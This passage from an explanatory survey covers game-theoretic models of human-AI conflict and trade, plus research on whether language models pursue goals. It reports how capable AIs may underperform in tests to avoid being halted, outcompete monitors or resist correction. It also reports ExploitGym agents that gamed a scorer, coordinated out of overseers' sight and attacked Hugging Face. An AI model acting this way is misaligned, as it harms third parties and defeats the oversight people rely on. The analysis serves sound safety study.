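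Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts. The systems would also need property rights, so that nobody could simply take what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged or destroyed them. Corporations already have all of these rights.

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. The proposal relies instead on a long series of small exchanges, which an attack would end. After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 each, trade has paid each side 5,001, more than it could get by attacking:

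| | A attacks | A trades |
|---|---|---|
| **H attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **H trades** | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is war, because a player that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help here too, by signalling to the AI that people intend to trade.

Their calculation leaves out discounting. They say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. With γ = 0.99, even an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth only 300. For the total to exceed 5,000, either γ must be above 0.9994 or each exchange must be worth more (over 50 if γ = 0.99). Peace therefore depends on how patient the two sides are and on how much they gain from trade compared with the gain from attacking.

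Future trade also has to remain valuable. If an attacker keeps what it has already earned, only the prospect of losing future trade can deter it. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a game with no known last round.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings fit the model, but they don't show what happens when one side may soon no longer need the other.

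### How long trade stays worthwhile

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if AI became better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

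An AI system whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. This trade makes sense if the system is short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, it would gain more by taking the energy people use and letting them starve.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AI. People can control a weak system without offering it anything, and a system that could easily defeat humanity and had no use for human work would lose nothing by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think the range between these extremes is wide, because even a very capable system may be short of something that people can help it save.

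They would not give AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, since either could quickly upset the balance of power. They would also deny AI systems comprehensive privacy, which could hide such a change. The law could recognize a system's contracts and property only as long as the system did not use its wealth to become more dangerous.

### War as a failed bargain

War destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful division to fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and any peaceful split that gives each more than 40% is better for both.

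Simon Goldstein asks whether such bargains would succeed in a separate paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war?* Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Goldstein argues two causes of failure are unusually likely between humans and AI. They may lack information about each other, and they may be unable to commit to an agreement.

Suppose war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of what they are dividing. If each side believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 60% from war, and no split can satisfy both. Suppose instead that the odds are even today, but both sides know that the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. The AI will then accept no less than 72%, leaving people with at most 28%, whereas they can expect 40% by fighting now. The AI would gain by promising to accept an even split next year, but people have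 no reason to believe it would keep that promise once it was stronger.

### A peace that leaves people worse off

Mohseni compares the outcome of successful bargaining with the world before AI. Biologists call a relationship mutualism if it leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, the outcome it would get if bargaining failed, which may be worse than what it had before the two met.

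In his model, H and A divide one unit of resources. H gets a share x, and H's payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, H had all the resources and s was 1, which gives a baseline of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s, so H can match that baseline with a share of 1/s. If resources become five times as productive, H needs a fifth of them.

A uses its share to pursue its own goal. Its output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, A produces only a fraction of that output. Mohseni calls this fraction A's independence. It is 0 if A can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them at all. A's payoff is

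(1 − w) × A's output + w × H's payoff

where the care weight w measures how much A cares about H.

A's baseline is what it could produce with all the resources and no human help. If bargaining fails, H loses some fraction of its pre-AI payoff, either through fighting or because A takes land, energy and materials. If that fraction is one half, H's disagreement point is about 0.32.

Suppose A doesn't care about people at all and its independence is 0.7. It can produce 0.7κ alone, so it will give up at most 30% of the resources in return for human help. H needs 20% to sustain its labour, so both can gain. If H gets 25%, its payoff is 0.71 and A produces 0.75κ. But if A's independence is 0.85, it will give up at most 15%, which is too little for H. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only while A's independence is below 0.8. A's capability, κ, doesn't affect this limit because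 it multiplies what A produces both with and without people.

Even if such a deal exists, H may not get it. Suppose people need only 5% of the resources to keep working and A has nearly all the bargaining power. A can then give H about 7.6% of the resources, which leaves H with a payoff of 0.32, its disagreement point. This is half of H's payoff before AI, even if A depends on people completely.

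People also have leverage if they can harm A. When A is fully independent and doesn't care about people, it will leave them at least a fifth of the resources only if they could otherwise destroy at least a fifth of what it could produce. If the damage people can do stays the same while A becomes more capable, this share shrinks towards zero. A would be better off without people, so this would not be mutualism.

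These results are the basis of Mohseni's criticism of Salib and Goldstein. Legal rights support trade only while trade is worth more to A than breaking the agreement, and A's gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. Comparative advantage means that people still add something, but it must be worth more than the share they need. If several groups can supply the same thing, A can also make them compete until each gets only its disagreement point. Laws can still bind A after people have lost their leverage only if something enforces them. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be another AI, which must itself care about people, or a constraint inside A, which is a form of alignment.

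Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails once people have nothing to offer. In Mohseni's model, people could fall below their old standard of living well before then, without a war.

### How much the AI has to care

Once A is fully independent, only care can keep people above their baseline. To give H a fifth of the resources, A has to give up κ/5 of its own output, and H gains 0.63. A prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63w is greater than (1 − w)κ/5. If A has all the bargaining power, it gives up resources only as long as each further bit adds more to its payoff through H than it costs, so w must be higher still. Mohseni's formulas give these minimum values when s is 5:

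| A's capability (κ) | Minimum w under any bargain | Minimum w if A has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The exact numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs. Mohseni claims only that the required w approaches 1 as A becomes more capable. This claim assumes that the value of extra resources to A grows without limit compared with their value to people, which he calls the premise of insatiable goals.

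Without that premise, near-perfect alignment isn't necessary. For example, if s grows as fast as κ, a w of about 0.73 can always be enough. Mohseni ran 16,384 combinations of parameters with and without the premise. About 42% required a w of at least 0.9 when A's appetite grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities. The limit on exchange doesn't depend on the premise, so even an A with modest goals may have to care about people to some extent.

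A's concern for H affects bargaining less when A relies on an imperfect measure of H's payoff. Suppose A gives a weight w of 0.9 to a measure that is half H's payoff and half a constant. A then bargains as if it gave H's actual payoff a weight of about 0.82.

People may also value being able to correct A, which A may have a reason to resist, as in the off-switch game. If people give control a weight of 0.3 and A's goal is fully achieved, A needs a w of at least 0.5 to accept a 30% chance of correction and 0.75 to accept a 90% chance. More effective oversight therefore requires an A that cares more. This holds even if A's goals are satiable, but it assumes that no amount of consumption could make up for a complete loss of control.

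### Promises, concealment and selection

Mohseni then lets people halt AI development before A becomes more capable and independent. They do so if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one, even when some other later division would be better for both sides. A could prevent the halt by committing to such a division in advance. But A may later be able to outwit whoever enforces the commitment, so Mohseni recommends securing commitments while people still have leverage.

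A moderate amount of care can make the problem worse, because an A that cares more offers people a better deal at the start, which gives them more to lose by continuing development. In one example, people halted development wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations when w was 0, in 86% when it was 0.8, and in none when it was at least 0.998.

People also need to know how capable an AI system is. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable system gains by performing badly in tests, provided that hiding its ability takes little effort and is hard to detect. This holds even for an aligned system, because it may also value being allowed to continue. In Mohseni's equilibrium, all highly capable systems hide their ability, so hiding it is not evidence of misalignment. The equilibrium assumes that highly capable systems are not too common, because otherwise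 people would stop trusting poor test results.

Selection can also undermine AI systems' care for people. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave 20% to people, and misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half of their resources, the average loss is 25%. This is more than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 30%, the average loss is 15% and misaligned variants take over. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With a detection rate that starts at 50%, misaligned variants take over once they exceed 20% of the population.

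When several AI systems care about people, each would rather let the others use their resources to help. The systems that help least then keep the most resources and grow fastest, so one well-aligned AI would not solve this problem.

Some people may keep their leverage much longer than others. In another example, 5% of people control something that A needs, such as computer chips. This group stays above its baseline, even if A doesn't care about it at all, until A's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs A's level of care, w, to be 0.81 to stay above their baseline when A's independence is only 0.5. Mohseni attributes this gap to his assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

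### Objections to Mohseni's argument

Very unequal partners sometimes live together for a long time in nature. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from separate organisms and still live inside larger cells. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

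Another objection is that economic growth will make people cheap to support. Mohseni agrees that growth could reduce how much A must care about people to support them, but an independent A that doesn't care about them at all would still lose something by doing so. He also accepts that people would keep their baseline if A left them and their resources alone. His prediction that they will be worse off than before AI therefore depends on A wanting resources that they have. A could get these without starting a war, by outbidding people for land and energy.

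The argument also assumes, without deriving it from the model, that A's independence will rise with its capability. Mohseni acknowledges that A might always depend on people if new tasks for them keep appearing. Exchange could then continue to benefit people if they contributed enough and had enough bargaining power.

### Market discipline inside firms

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a milder conflict, in which AI agents can't attack anyone or take over the firms they work for. The firms own computing capacity and let the agents decide how to use it. Each agent values its firm's expected profit, but also a "proxy score" from an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

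Prices discourage the agents from diverting capacity. If all of them move half of their useful capacity to the unauthorized task, output falls by about 13% in Pinter's main numerical illustration. Firms want fewer workers, so wages fall by 13% too. Useful AI work is now scarcer and the labour it needs is cheaper, so the profit from one more unit of useful AI work rises by 74%. Even if wages stayed the same, it would rise by 59%, because scarcity makes each remaining unit more productive.

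Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that the agents' total diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of the economy's output. One motivation is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which harmed a firm other than the agents' owner. In the model, this loss of output reduces profits but not the agents' proxy scores. When an agent expects others to divert more, useful work becomes less attractive to it, so it diverts more too.

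Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. In the same illustration, where a disaster leaves only 1% of output, there are three equilibria. Agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, and the corresponding chances of disaster are roughly 14%, 83% and 99%. The feedback disappears if a disaster reduces the proxy score by the same proportion as profits.

Investors may also build too much AI capacity, because each ignores how its own AI agents affect wages and the risk to everyone else. In Pinter's model with one industry, a small coordinated cut in capacity can make people better off. With two industries, a cut can make them worse off, because more AI in one industry can raise the price of the other's product and encourage the agents there to do more useful work. In one example, a small charge on AI capacity helps people when applied to one industry but harms them when applied to the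 other.

Checking the agents more closely doesn't always help either. If every firm checks more closely, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets part of the improvement. Firms can do better by coordinating to shift a small amount of spending from AI capacity to checking.

Pinter got values for the key parameters by asking AI models. He collected 12 responses labelled as coming from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, but could not verify the exact versions. Each response included a best estimate of how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income would survive a disaster. He chose the remaining parameters himself.

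With these estimates, the model has a single equilibrium in every case. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk increases diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. Pinter points out that the low diversion is largely an input, because the AI models had already estimated that it would be low without shared risk. The calculation shows that shared risk makes little difference at those values.

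The estimates are also opinions, not measurements, and they come from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. In two of the 36 further scenarios that the AI models supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found that one combination of values within the ranges given in a single response produces three equilibria, although no response proposed that combination. He suggests estimating the parameters from data on how much capacity AI agents divert and how they respond to prices and to firms' reward rules.

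## Whether current AI systems act like agents with goals

Pinter gives each AI agent a payoff and works out how it responds to prices. Like most two-agent models, Pinter's model assumes that an AI system has a goal that stays fixed while the system acts. Testing this assumption on a real system requires a criterion that a system can fail, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function over histories.

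### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow, but it is not an agent because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

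Their main example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and choosing left does so with probability 0.3. An experimenter could now put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Either change makes left the better choice. If the mouse knows about the change and switches to left, its choice depends on the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions aim at.

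The test's result depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat keeps switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone does not count as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as one. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning usually fails the test once training has ended, while the training process passes.

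Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters also stay fixed after training, but a user's prompt can describe a change, and the model may respond to it much as a person would. A model could pass the test for some changes and fail it for others.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random. The observer may assume any level of competence. For a single decision, this means choosing the best value of β in the Boltzmann rule:

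MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π_β(action) is the probability the Boltzmann rule assigns to the action the system took, and n is the number of available actions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best value of β is about 0.69, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log probability is then

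0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

Doubling every utility does not change the score, because halving β cancels it out. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour can be predicted from the cheese's location just as well. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a higher score on a longer task does not by itself mean that a system is more goal-directed.

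The observer also needs a hypothesis about the goal. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 if the hypothesized goal is cheese and 0.69 if it is being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by picking the utility function in a set that best predicts the behavior. A larger set makes it easier to find a function that fits.

Two different goals can also lead to the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a misaligned system may also find it useful to behave well.

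### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in the preferences that language models state. They wrote the questions from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked the questions in both orders, usually ten times each, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones.

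They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

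Such a function cannot fit circular preferences, so a good fit is evidence that a model's preferences are consistent. The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided each preference.

Other tests came closer to the assumptions of a Markov decision process. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues also described 20 small processes, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting states as means to the final ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

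The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the utility function still failed to predict many answers.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strongest preferences were reversed, a result relevant to the off-switch game. They note that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

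### How much the answers depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the preferences of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software tasks. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

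The order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always chose the money when offered $10,000 and always chose the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. Averaging over both orders counted these answers as a 50–50 split, which improved the fit of the utility function. The example supports their interpretation, but it also means that someone who asks only once may mistake indifference for a preference.

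Asking about the same values in a different way can change the answer more seriously. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Neither answer shows how the model would allocate medical supplies, which is the behaviour that a reward function for A should predict.

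### How much effort a model puts into a task

Stated preferences also do not show how hard a model will work for a result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

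Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model that could build a 17.5 cm tower builds a 17 cm one. The model achieves 2 cm of a possible 2.5 cm improvement over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out what a model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, then ran 10,000 simulations to calculate how tall a tower it could build with estimates that accurate. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes despite random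 changes to its actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than it could have.

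The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a lasting property of a model. But a model with a low score may still have goals. If training also rewarded short answers, a model that stops measuring early could be balancing the user's goal against another one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and test only goals stated in the prompt.

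### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that reliably pursued the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that differs between runs. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. For example, suppose a model's code passes a software test in 80% of runs. The error is 0.2, of which bias² accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 and variance for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. If the code failed every time, incoherence would be 0.

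Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 runs each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared long and short runs on the same question. The long and short runs were about equally accurate.

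Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

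These findings are compatible with the coherent preferences reported in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues summarized many answers to short questions, which averages out much of the variation. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging the answers of several runs reduces variance without changing bias. An agent acting in the world usually cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

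Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause accidents through unpredictable mistakes more often than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The tasks they tested had clear correct answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that consistent errors could dominate where such a mismatch exists.

Their measure also counts rare failures as incoherent even when each one is purposeful. If an agent deliberately deceived its user in one run out of 100, its incoherence would be 99%, even if it had planned the deception carefully.

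### What OpenAI's agents were pursuing

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides evidence about newer systems in a less controlled setting. The attackers were AI agents taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on tens of thousands of agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

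The agents appeared to be pursuing a passing score. On a solvable task, an agent with this goal may behave just like one that wants to do the task properly. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, which made it possible to tell the two goals apart. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to get a pass from the automated scorer anyway.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI's version made no such check. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

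A passing score does not explain everything the agents did. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

This evidence is limited because METR studied only agents that had used the message board, could not query the main model involved, and relied heavily on other AI systems to analyse the records. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

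Agents can overreach without seeking long-term power. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or excessive actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that the agents' goals end with the task, whereas the theorem about shutdown concerns agents that care about their long-run average reward.

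### Whether copies are one player or many

A player in a Markov game has one policy and one reward function. Copies of a model have the same parameters but act on different information. If they all receive the same payoff, a modeller can treat them as one player whose parts have different information, like the imaginary coordinator in an assistance game. If each copy's payoff depends only on its own score, every copy is a separate player.

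The agents in the July incident fit neither description exactly. They worked on large joint projects, and while one coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

But the agents had separate tasks and scores, and several different models took part. METR reports that the agents sometimes came into conflict and developed rules for stopping or vetoing one another's actions. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take risks for the group. A single player would not have to persuade its own parts, though it might have to send information between them.

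The sacrifices are weaker evidence for a single player than they may seem. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing its task, and running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of 20 other agents by 5 percentage points each. The others would gain one expected pass in total, and the agent would lose half a pass. A single player would run the experiment and a selfish agent would refuse, but an agent that gives other agents' passes a weight of λ relative to its own would also run it if λ were above 0.5.

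If the agent's own chance were 1%, a λ just over 0.01 would be enough. Many of the agents that took such risks had little budget left or believed they could no longer pass. Their behaviour suggests some concern for the group, but not that they valued other agents' success as much as their own.

The right number of players also depends on the question. A model of how one agent earns its score can treat that agent as a player, but a model of shutdown may need to include the whole group, because the others can continue a project after someone stops one agent. Some agents arranged for information to reach the message board after their own runs had ended.

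### Which assumptions fit current systems

The evidence that an AI system has one goal overall is weaker than the evidence that it has a goal within a particular prompt. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different utility functions depending on its role, so a modeller who uses a single R_A has to say which role it describes.

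Stability over time has more support for short questions than for long tasks. The usual models also assume a constant discount factor, but GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later fitted a hyperbolic curve instead, in which the rate of discounting falls with delay. Suppose an agent divides the value of money arriving in n months by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, which it values at about $955. But it prefers $1,050 in 13 months, which it values at about $457, to $1,000 in 12 months, which it values at about $455. A year later, it would reverse that second choice. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models' choices better, so greater size did not bring the models closer to a constant discount factor.

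The experiments on preferences, effort and incoherence used models from 2025 or earlier. Agents in the July 2026 incident persisted much longer than the block-stacking models, but on different tasks, so the incident does not show how much stability has improved.

It is also uncertain whether current systems' goals concern only states of the world. The preference questions offered only outcomes, so they could not test whether a model's preferences also depend on how an outcome comes about. The ExploitGym agents were trying to get a pass, which they expected to depend on the record of their earlier actions. A function R(s) can represent this goal only if the state includes that record, just as it had to include A's promise.

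Treating A as one player is reasonable when an agent works alone on its own task, but it is a poor default when many copies can communicate, because they may share some goals and compete over others.
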